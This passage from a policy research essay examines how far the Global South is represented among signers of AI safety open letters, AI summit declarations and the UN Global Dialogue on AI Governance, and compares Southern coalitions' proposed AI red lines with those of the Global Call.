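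Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names. In the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter*, one commenter complained that the institute hadn't held submitted names back for verification. The institute soon improved its checks, but on 31 March it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Counting countries from those names alone could mislead, because the top of a list can differ greatly from the rest, as it does in the 2023 extinction statement.

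The early totals are also confusing. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March, while the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors in its answers, first published the same day. (The institute kept updating that page, so its figures may be later.) Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months. But the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put it at more than 30,000 in September, and the letter's page now shows 31,810. The 50,000 may have included submissions that later failed the checks, which would mean the checks removed more than a third of them.

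People could sign the superintelligence statement on the Future of Life Institute's site or through a parallel petition by Ekō, an international campaign group. The forum user plex, who shared the institute's statement online, thought Ekō's version involved less checking.

The best current total for the statement is 134,015, which the Future of Life Institute displayed on its main site in both June and August 2026. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō, but this figure is almost certainly old. It falls between the "almost 65,000" in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the 110,000 that PauseAI, the campaign group behind *Don't Let AI Companies Gamble With Our Future*, was citing by March 2026. The main site's total was the same in June and August, which suggests that either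 people have stopped signing or the counter is no longer being updated.

### The best-known signers

Without a country breakdown, only the famous signers can practically be counted. The table below covers 40 of the best-known signers of the pause letter, chosen for fame rather than position in the list. For the superintelligence statement, it covers 33 people drawn from the launch release, the October newsletter and the first ten names on the statement's front page.

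The release is Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute's site now dates it to March 2026, five months after the launch. The first ten names come from *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Country or group | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
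| United States | 28 (70%) | 19 (58%) |
| Canada | 4 (10%) | 3 (9%) |
| United Kingdom | 4 (10%) | 4 (12%) |
| Rest of Europe, and Israel | 4 (10%) | 5 (15%) |
| Mainland China | 0 | 2 (6%) |
| Global South | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 33 |

A few placements are debatable, such as counting Prince Harry under the United States because he lives there, but changing them would not move anyone into the Global South. The zeros apply only to these famous names, and lesser-known people in South Africa and Chile did sign the pause letter.

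Counting signers by country of birth would place Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signer, in the Global South, because he was born in South Africa. This is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks the letter is an elite project.

The two Chinese signers in the table are Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Peng Zhang, apparently the chief executive of Z.ai. Both names come from the newsletter. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report on the launch in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, also identified Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua as a signer. None of the three appears in the launch release. The Center for AI Safety had displayed its Chinese signers prominently in 2023, but the Future of Life Institute was trying to reach a different audience. The first ten names on the front page are seven Americans, two scientists based in Canada and Richard Branson. The Americans include Steve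 Bannon and Glenn Beck, conservative media figures whose followers might not welcome a petition that advertised its Chinese support.

### Signers from outside science

The superintelligence statement's organizers sought supporters well beyond science. Besides Bannon and Beck, the political names include Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson and seven former members of the US Congress. The release also lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The entertainers include Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Kate Bush, Grimes and Natasha Lyonne.

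The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It may well be the broadest politically, since both Bannon and Rice signed, but every religious, political and entertainment figure the institute publicized is based in North America or Europe.

The religious signers are the most surprising case. The three religious leaders in the release are two American evangelicals and an Italian friar, even though most of the world's Christians now live in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and church networks would have been a natural way to find prominent supporters there. The release names no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist leader, but such leaders may be among the other signers.

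The release describes a "growing global consensus". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added that the institute had asked and received a clear no. In the poll published with the statement, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but the poll surveyed only Americans. Aguirre may also have had the petition in mind. Anyone could sign it, but people who sign a petition against something are not a representative sample of humanity either.

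The institute's next big statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was even more American. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. This is a sensible coalition for passing laws in Washington, and it was probably not meant to represent the world.

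### Interviews with early signers of the pause letter

For a course in spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, wrote the only detailed study of the pause letter's signers. They emailed the first hundred signers who had public addresses, and then almost every early signer from MIT, where they expected their messages to get through. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed. The students spoke with 21 of them in person or remotely, and the rest filled in a form. They acknowledge in the paper that the sample is tiny and biased.

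The contributors came from five continents, according to the paper, but it gives no count by country. It thanks 26 signers by name and describes the jobs of 20 of them, which is enough for a rough count:

| Country | Signers with a described job |
|---|---|
| United States | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 4 |
| Canada | 1 |
| Sweden | 1 |
| South Africa | 1 |
| Chile | 1 |
| Probably India | 1 |

Two or three of the 20 therefore work in the Global South. They are Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, who also signed the extinction statement; Alejandro Bernardin of a research foundation in Santiago; and probably Arvind Tiwary, a technology entrepreneur. That is 10% to 15%, compared with 4% of the extinction statement's signers, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much. The extra emails to MIT also inflate the American count. Because the students contacted only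 early signers, many of whom had received personal invitations, the results can't be generalized to the roughly 30,000 people who signed later.

The study is more informative about what a signature means. Almost none of the interviewees had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Rosman weighed up the text and found that, on average, it matched his beliefs. Some interviewees wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. A hundred signatures from Kenya would therefore not show that a hundred Kenyans wanted a pause.

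Some interviewees worried about what scholars call AI colonialism, in which AI repeats colonial patterns by exploiting cheap labor and spreading the values of a few rich countries. The two signers the paper quotes on this subject, Alan Winfield and Alessandro Perilli, both work in Britain. Winfield was angry about how Meta's contractors treated content moderators in Kenya, and Perilli didn't want one narrow group of developers deciding how AI answers people everywhere. Rosman and Bernardin appear elsewhere in the paper, discussing fraud, unemployment and who will get the money, which also worried their colleagues in richer countries. Signers who worry about the Global South therefore don't necessarily come from there, and in this small sample the concern was more common than signatures from the region.

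### Why an open form does not produce a representative list

An open form lets people sign without the organizer's approval, but they still have to hear about the letter. If a request to sign reaches a million Americans and 50,000 Nigerians, and 1% of each group signs, the list will have 10,000 Americans and 500 Nigerians. That is a ratio of 20 to 1, even though the two groups are equally willing to sign.

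The timing of the signatures suggests that publicity matters a great deal. The pause letter passed 30,000 signatures within six months and gained fewer than 2,000 in the next three years. The superintelligence statement had more than 800 signers when it was released and over 15,000 later that day. Nearly half of its current signers had signed by the end of October, within about ten days of the launch, so the final list depends heavily on who the news reached in that period.

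News of the statement reached Asia on launch day, when The Nation Thailand published *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). But readers in Bangkok wouldn't gather from a headline about 800 leaders that they could sign too. The direct requests to sign came through channels closer to the institute, including its English-language newsletter, which had over 60,000 subscribers, and a YouTube video by Siliconversations, a channel friendly to the cause. The newsletter names six media outlets, five of them American and the sixth the Guardian.

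Local institutions can add to this unevenness. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* publicized the pause letter because Bengio headed the Quebec institute. A university in Jakarta with no famous signer had no comparable reason to announce the letter. Local promotion can also reduce the unevenness, as it may have done for the Global Call in Turkey. The Future of Life Institute's network is mostly in the United States and Europe. In October 2025 it advertised national representative posts for the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea.

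Language is less of an obstacle now that browsers can translate a page, but it still affects who comes across a letter and shares it. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Spanish, Hindi, Chinese or Indonesian. The translations were useful choices for readers in Dakar, Cairo and São Paulo, but without a country breakdown there is no way to tell whether they brought in any signers. In December 2026 the language menu on the institute's home page offered only English, French and German. The superintelligence statement needs translation less because it is only about 30 words long.

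About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and many of those who do, especially in poorer countries, have only a phone. According to the pause letter's page, the full list of signers may not display properly on a mobile device or slow connection. A display problem wouldn't stop anyone from signing, but it would make it harder to check whether colleagues have.

People's motivation to sign also depends on whom the organizers plan to lobby. The Team Human pledge lists the United States first in its country menu, above Afghanistan. It includes a postal code field so that the signature can be sent to the signer's district representative, and the Center for AI Safety will take the names to Washington and Brussels. The online creators promoting the pledge have more than 300 million subscribers, presumably including many in India and Brazil, but someone in Dhaka may reasonably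 doubt that their signature would matter to a congressional office.

The missing breakdown would not be difficult to produce. Ekō probably already has some of the data, since Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), its sign-up page for the later statement, requires a country with each name. For the pause letter, a researcher could draw 400 names at random from the full list and look up where those people work. If the true Southern share were 10%, the sample estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of it. It would be harder to locate people who gave only a name and a job, such as the thousands who may have signed simply as software developers.

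## Declarations signed by governments

Identifying where signers come from takes guesswork for the petitions but not for government declarations, because the signers are countries. The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced a declaration with a list of the countries that signed it.

Three of the lists below come from the host governments: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) and the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The Seoul list comes from a Japanese ministry's copy of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which names every signer in its first paragraph.

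| Declaration | States | Other signers | From the Global South | From Africa | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | EU | 8 (28%) | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | EU | 8 (30%) | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | 15–16 (26–28%) | 7 | No | No | Yes |
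| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | EU, a UN agricultural fund | 36–41 (40–46%) | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shares count only states. The 29 Bletchley states include New Zealand, which joined in October 2024. The ranges depend on whether Fiji and the Central Asian states count as part of the Global South. Kazakhstan signed in Paris, and all of Central Asia except Turkmenistan signed in New Delhi. Armenia, which signed in both places, counts here as European.

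The Paris total is slightly uncertain because HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, while the Élysée lists 60. If the four extra signatories were all Southern states, the Southern share would still be only 31% or 32%.

These shares are far above the 4% of individual signers on the 2023 extinction statement and the 7% to 11% on the Global Call. But each state counts once, so India and the Seychelles have equal weight. The Global South has between 113 and 130 of the UN's 193 member states, or roughly 60% to 67%. Measured against that share, its representation ratio was between 0.4 and 0.5 at the first three summits and about 0.7 in New Delhi.

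The UK invited few Southern countries to Bletchley, but they included several of the most populous. The eight Southern governments there govern about 2.4 billion people, nearly half the population of the Global South, and more than half of those people are in India. The Southern signers in New Delhi govern about 3.2 billion.

### From catastrophic harm to access

The Bletchley signers warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

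The Paris text has no such warning. It mentions the work on safety at the two earlier summits, includes a promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, and lists access to AI first among its priorities. The words "risk" and "safety" don't appear in the New Delhi text. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recommends voluntary measures led by industry, and most of the rest is about affordable access, skills, science and economic growth.

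The subject changed less abruptly than this suggests, since the Bletchley signers also wanted to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. Still, the first two lists of signatures are much easier to cite as government support for action on extreme risks than the last two.

The number of Southern governments that signed grew as the subject moved toward development, from eight to 15 or 16 in Paris and then to at least 36 in New Delhi. Their share of all signers hardly changed between Seoul and Paris, because the number of EU member states on the list went from five to all 27. If EU members are left out of every list, the Southern share rose each time, from 35% at Bletchley to 36% in Seoul, 48% in Paris and 57% in New Delhi (using the low figures for the last two).

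Most of the growth disappears if China and the borderline places are counted as Southern. The Southern share of all states is then 48% at Bletchley, 48% in Seoul, 33% or 34% in Paris, and between 48% and 53% in New Delhi, where this count adds seven states: China, Russia, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Bletchley and Seoul lists were short, and each had five borderline signers: Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

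Africa's share has grown only slightly under any of these rules. African countries were 10% of the states at Bletchley, 11% in Seoul, 12% in Paris and 13% in New Delhi, compared with 28% of the UN's members.

Four summits are too few to establish why the number of signers from the Global South grew, especially since several things changed at once. India hosted the last summit and had co-chaired the one in Paris. The guest lists were longer, and the New Delhi text required so little that a government with no interest in AI policy could easily have signed it. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times by a direct count, though CeSIA complained of 15. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also found the operational details thin.

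The host seems to have influenced who signed the New Delhi declaration. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all signed it, and none of them had signed an earlier summit declaration. All five are India's neighbors and belong to the same regional organization. The subject may also have attracted them, but they had good diplomatic reasons to attend a summit hosted by India whatever its agenda.

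The subject-matter explanation fits Nigeria poorly. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, in Seoul and in Paris, but isn't on the New Delhi list. South Africa signed only in Paris. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African states on all four lists, and Chile, India and Indonesia are also on all four. So at least some governments in the Global South were willing to sign a warning about catastrophic harm when asked. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If the Global South's share of signers falls again there, the case that the host influences who signs will look stronger.

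### How a state gets onto the list

Apart from New Zealand, the countries that signed at Bletchley were the same as those invited. The signature block is headed "The countries represented were", and the UK government's announcement (2023) described them as leading AI nations that it had convened. A country that was not invited could not join the original group, so its absence is not evidence of what its government thought of the text.

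On the second day of the summit, a smaller group made up of the leaders of ten states and the EU met AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The states were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows that the same ten states and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. The group did not include China or any country from the Global South. Ministers from the Global South joined only the broader statement on the second day of the Seoul summit.

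The later hosts invited many more countries, and attending no longer meant signing. More than 90 countries attended the Paris summit and about 60 signed its statement, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The best-known countries that did not sign, the United Kingdom and the United States, are rich. A British government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, and US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). But at least 30 other countries also attended without signing, and very few of them have publicly explained why.

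About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and 90 have signed its declaration. India kept the list open after the summit. The list had 88 countries and organizations on 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) names Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as the next three. Colombia, which is missing from an earlier copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, brought the total to 92 countries and organizations. All four additions are in the Global South, and they raised its share of the signing countries from 37% to 40%.

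Governments decide whether to sign a declaration before the summit opens. The EU's member states approved its endorsement of the Paris text in writing on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). A year later, they had a revised draft of the New Delhi text more than a week before the summit (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). European governments could therefore discuss both texts with each other before committing. A small foreign ministry in Africa or the Caribbean has fewer people to read a draft and no equivalent working party to discuss it with, which might explain some of the missing signatures better than disagreement does.

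### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

The most widely used figure on the exclusion of the Global South comes from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of experts set up in October 2023. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Here is how they were distributed among the UN's regional groups:

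| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 118 | 193 |

The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, helped draft it. A country did not count merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

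The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on which initiatives were counted. The only seven countries party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, which is inevitable because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement. The G20 also restricts its membership. The advisory body left out regional initiatives and everything done through the UN itself, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. The 118 countries therefore had some part in international discussion of AI, but were outside the discussions that the richer countries had organized among themselves and their guests, which included the two summits most concerned with extreme risks.

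The figure of 118 countries is now out of date. Regional totals give a minimum for how many of them have since signed a summit declaration. Only six African countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives, and 12 signed in New Delhi, so at least six of those 12 were newcomers. The same subtraction gives at least five newcomers from Latin America and the Caribbean and 14 from Asia and the Pacific, for a total of at least 25. Including the Paris signers raises the minimum to 30.

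That leaves at most 88 countries outside both the original seven initiatives and the two later summits. Many of them are in Africa, where 39 of the 54 states, including Ghana, Uganda, Algeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have signed none of the four summit declarations. Joining gave the newcomers only weak representation, because they endorsed a text that was already finished and mostly voluntary.

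### The UN dialogue of July 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that no host can restrict to selected guests. The Secretary-General invited heads of state and government to the first session, according to the ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026). The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

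The United Nations reports delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. Even if every UN member missing from the lower count was Southern, more than 80 Southern governments took part, about twice the 41 to 46 that have signed any of the four summit declarations.

However, the meeting produced no declaration for governments to sign, so they could only attend. It ended with a summary by its two co-chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary notes calls for more computing power, data and skills, and says developing countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as access to it. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, which had signed none of the summit declarations. The Global Network Initiative's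 *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of co-chairs as an attempt to move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings.

The preparations for Geneva offer better evidence than the four summits about how a text's subject matter affects which governments sign it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only kind of participant to rank building capacity first. Most other groups, including the civil society organizations that also made statements there, put safety first. Most of the world's governments are Southern, so this is consistent with the idea that a text about access will attract more of them than one about catastrophe, but it doesn't establish that without a breakdown by region.

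Some specialists who discussed the summer's meetings later that month thought Geneva was the first real chance for Southern governments to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. It may also be short-lived, since the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The United States and China are gathering governments into separate groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a June statement on AI and economic growth, and that 29 signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Ten partners joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, also in June. Five of the ten are Latin American, and three of those (Argentina, El Salvador and Panama) had signed none of the summit declarations. Counting initiatives like these would shrink the 118 further,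 but a supply chain agreement gives a country like Panama very little say over how dangerous models are tested.

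## Calls written by organizations in the Global South

The organizers of the 2023 extinction statement, the mass petitions and the Global Call wrote their texts in Europe or North America and then looked for signers, so it is hard to tell from a missing signature what someone in the Global South wants. Proposals that Southern organizations write themselves are better evidence of their views. Two coalitions and an African research group sent proposals to the UN for its July 2026 dialogue in Geneva, and all three asked for some kind of binding limit on AI. Only one known member of the coalitions is among the organizations that signed the Global Call.

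### The Global South Alliance

Data Privacy Brasil, India's Aapti Institute and Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative founded the Global South Alliance around the start of 2023 and make up its steering committee. All three work on digital rights or technology policy. The table below lists the first 13 members, as given in the coalition's report on its work in 2024, Global South Alliance (2025), and the 13 that joined in May 2025, as given in Data Privacy Brasil's *The Global South Alliance welcomes 13 new members*.

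| Region | Members | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | CIPESA, Pollicy and Threats (Uganda), Paradigm Initiative (Nigeria), KICTANet (Kenya), Research ICT Africa (South Africa), Digital Access (Cameroon), Dukingire Isi Yacu (Burundi), Jokkolabs Banjul (Gambia), Masaar (Egypt) |
| Latin America | 8 | Data Privacy Brasil, InternetLab and Aláfia Lab (Brazil), Derechos Digitales and Fundación Multitudes (Chile), Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (Argentina), Internet Bolivia (Bolivia), TEDIC (Paraguay) |
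| Asia | 7 | Aapti Institute and Center for Communication Governance (India), Bolo Bhi and Digital Rights Foundation (Pakistan), PIKAT (Indonesia), Centre for Policy Alternatives (Sri Lanka), Freedom Forum (Nepal) |
| Several regions | 1 | Tech Global Institute |

These members come from at least 18 countries, while the 16 Southern organizations on the Global Call come from 10. The spread is partly deliberate. The Global Call's organizers set no regional targets, but the Alliance planned to divide its 13 new places evenly among Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Global South Alliance unveils digital library and opens membership applications*. The Alliance ended up with five new members from Africa, three from Asia and four from Latin America, plus Tech Global Institute. An organization can join if it is located in the Global South or if most of its leaders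 come from there.

The Global South Alliance sent the UN its proposals on 30 April 2026 in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The first outcome it wanted was agreed definitions of AI red lines, which are boundaries around uses of AI too dangerous to human rights, democracy or the well-being of society to allow. It also wanted the dialogue to work out how to implement moratoria, which suspend an activity and, unlike permanent red lines, can end once safeguards exist. To support moratoria, the Alliance relied on a 2021 report by the UN human rights office, so this argument predates the 2023 extinction statement.

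One of the Global South Alliance's reasons for wanting clear limits is "ethics dumping", in which developers test experimental AI in countries with no rules against it. If the European Union bans a face recognition system, for example, the manufacturer may still be able to sell it to police elsewhere. The coalition's later paper, *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), therefore calls on governments to examine how moratoria could cover development, sale and transfer across borders as well as use. It gives mass surveillance and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as examples. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* similarly argue that a treaty would stop companies from escaping regulation by moving to less strict countries.

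The UN's questionnaire let each organization choose up to four priorities from a list of seven. The Alliance chose safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, the social and cultural effects of AI, and compatibility between countries' rules. It did not choose capacity building, which governments ranked first in their submissions. It did, however, ask for money for capacity building elsewhere in the text.

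The Alliance was still critical of what it called the narrow focus on "AI safety" at past summits. It did not want governance "shaped primarily by hypothetical future risks" and listed existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers who prepare data for AI. Its own idea of safety includes democratic oversight and public accountability. But safety researchers would recognize some of its requests. It wants companies to support their safety claims by disclosing how they tested a system and how often it fails in each language. Failure rates for each language would be important if, for example, a chatbot's safeguards worked in English but not in Yoruba.

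The submission is in the Alliance's name and has no list of signers, so 26 is the number of members, not signatures. Global South Alliance (2024), an earlier position paper that came out of the members' meetings, warned that it did not represent all of their views.

### The joint statement with the Global Digital Justice Forum

The second coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, has a broader membership that includes trade unions, feminist groups and organizations that monitor corporations. Its secretariat is the Indian nonprofit IT for Change, according to the nonprofit's *Global Digital Justice Forum*.

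The Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil society organizations from the Global South, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue a joint statement* (2026), but this simplifies its membership. APC, an international network of digital rights groups that helped bring the Forum together, describes it as a project of Southern organizations and their Northern allies. The Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) listed 15 members, six of them headquartered in Europe or North America: ETC Group, Global Policy Forum, GRESEA, Public Services International, SOMO and the Transnational Institute. The Southern members included Equidad in Mexico, Social Watch in Uruguay and Third World Network in Malaysia. The Forum has since tripled in size, so its current balance could be quite different.

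The Global Digital Justice Forum's own submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), is tougher on companies than the Alliance's. It calls on governments to replace voluntary safety commitments with binding standards, with compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems are released and audits afterwards. It also supports the UN human rights office's proposal to suspend high-risk systems and ban any use of AI that is inherently incompatible with human rights law.

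The Forum complains that a pro-industry approach dominates debates about AI safety, but it doesn't dismiss safety research. It takes its evidence that harms from AI are growing from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Its demand for audits resembles one that Bengio and other scientists made at Ditchley Park in 2023.

The two coalitions issued their joint statement just before the Geneva meeting. CIPESA (2026), one of the Alliance's Ugandan members, published the full text. The coalitions want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, and a UN treaty that would hold multinational companies responsible for abuses in their supply chains.

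Most of the statement is about who owns AI and who profits from it. The coalitions want poorer countries to have more control over their data, and a publicly funded computing network modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also want to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all countries share responsibility for a problem but richer ones must do more to solve it. For AI, this would mean global commitments to fund infrastructure in the South.

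The statement accuses "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" of dominating AI. These Southern groups therefore class Chinese companies with American ones, which is another reason to count China separately. They may not all feel the same way about the Chinese government. In *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, an article for Third World Network, Lean (2026) contrasts American deregulation with China's stated plan for global cooperation and shared benefits.

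The table compares the coalitions' proposed prohibitions and moratoria with the Global Call's examples of possible red lines.

| What would be off limits | Global Call's examples | Texts by the Alliance or the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Remote biometric recognition | Not by name | Yes |
| Spyware | No | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | Only of children | Yes |
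| Nuclear launch decisions by AI | Yes | No |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No |
| Severe cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| AI that copies or improves itself without permission | Yes | No |
| AI that people can't shut down | Yes | No |

The coalitions call for limits only on how AI is used, not on how AI systems behave. They don't mention extinction, and the only lack of control they describe in the joint statement is communities' lack of control over the infrastructure they depend on. Autonomous weapons are the only one of AI safety researchers' main worries that the coalitions clearly share.

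These texts are therefore good evidence of Southern support for binding international rules on AI, but not of support for the 2023 extinction statement. The coalitions also want some rules that are stricter than anything in the Global Call, such as a treaty on corporate liability.

### An African submission

The African Observatory on Responsible AI wrote its own submission to the UN after consulting experts and institutions across Africa. The Observatory is a project of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, whose head, Rachel Adams, is a headline signer of the Global Call.

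The African Observatory on Responsible AI wants clear commitments to red lines based on human rights, ideally in a "global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights". It admits that this would be difficult in the current political climate, and it doesn't propose any specific red lines. Its request is notable because on most other matters it prefers flexible frameworks to detailed rules, so that African countries can adapt them to their own economies.

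Severe risks have a small place in the submission. The Observatory uses four categories from the African Union's AI strategy:

- environmental risks, including the dumping of used AI hardware in Africa
- system-level risks, such as damage to democracy and greater inequality
- structural risks, which include cyberattacks, bias and job losses
- risks to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge

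Of these, cyberattacks come closest to the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing. The Observatory also wants countries to strengthen their ordinary crisis response to cope with harms from AI, which would help in any catastrophe, even one that no one had predicted.

The submission ends with a list of people who attended the consultation, but nothing indicates that they endorsed the final text. They include an official from Uganda's data protection office, a member of the South African Human Rights Commission and an employee of Meta. At least five work at African universities: Abiodun Modupe and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem at Pretoria, Anye Nyamnjoh at Cape Town, Dirk Brand at Stellenbosch and Damien Hanyurwimfura at the University of Rwanda. None of the five has signed the Global Call, and no one from an African university is among its headline and initial signers.

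So it was not hard for an organization that already knew African academics to find some who would discuss AI governance. The Observatory also recommends the Deep Learning Indaba as one of the communities that set the research agenda in Africa. The Global Call organizers do not mention this gathering in their accounts of their recruiting.

### Names on both lists

Of the Alliance's 26 members, only Paradigm Initiative is listed as an organization on the Global Call. None of the 15 members that the Forum named in 2023 is listed. The only individual signers who list a post at any of these organizations are Gbenga Sesan and Bridgette Ndlovu, both of Paradigm Initiative. Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance signed, but the center is not listed as an organization.

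Five countries have organizations both in the Alliance and on the Global Call:

| Country | In the Alliance | On the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Paradigm Initiative | Paradigm Initiative, Centre for Information Technology and Development, Tech Hive Advisory, Africa Tech for Development Initiative |
| India | Aapti Institute, Center for Communication Governance | Digital Futures Lab, Future Shift Labs, Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law |
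| Brazil | Data Privacy Brasil, InternetLab, Aláfia Lab | Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet |
| Nepal | Freedom Forum | Center for Media Research, ChildSafeNet |
| Gambia | Jokkolabs Banjul | Gambia Participates |

Even in a country as small as Gambia, the organizations that signed the Global Call differ from those in the Alliance. Egypt has a member in the Alliance but no identifiable signer on the Global Call. A country's absence from the Global Call, the better-known list, is therefore poor evidence that nobody there wants limits on AI.

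None of the missing organizations seems to have explained publicly why it hasn't signed, and the coalitions don't mention the Global Call in their 2026 texts. They may never have received a request to sign, or they may have had objections. The call says red lines should build on and enforce companies' voluntary commitments, which the Forum considers a failure, and its signers include OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. A coalition that blames American and Chinese companies for a new colonialism might not want to sign alongside them. But Paradigm Initiative, which helps run the Alliance, did sign.

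Reluctance to work with Northern groups is a less likely explanation. At least five members of the Alliance also belong to a mixed coalition described in Global Partners Digital's *Global Digital Rights Coalition*: the Center for Communication Governance, Data Privacy Brasil, Derechos Digitales, Digital Rights Foundation and Fundación Multitudes. After the Geneva meeting, the Alliance and the Forum wrote a joint assessment with that coalition and two others, published as Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

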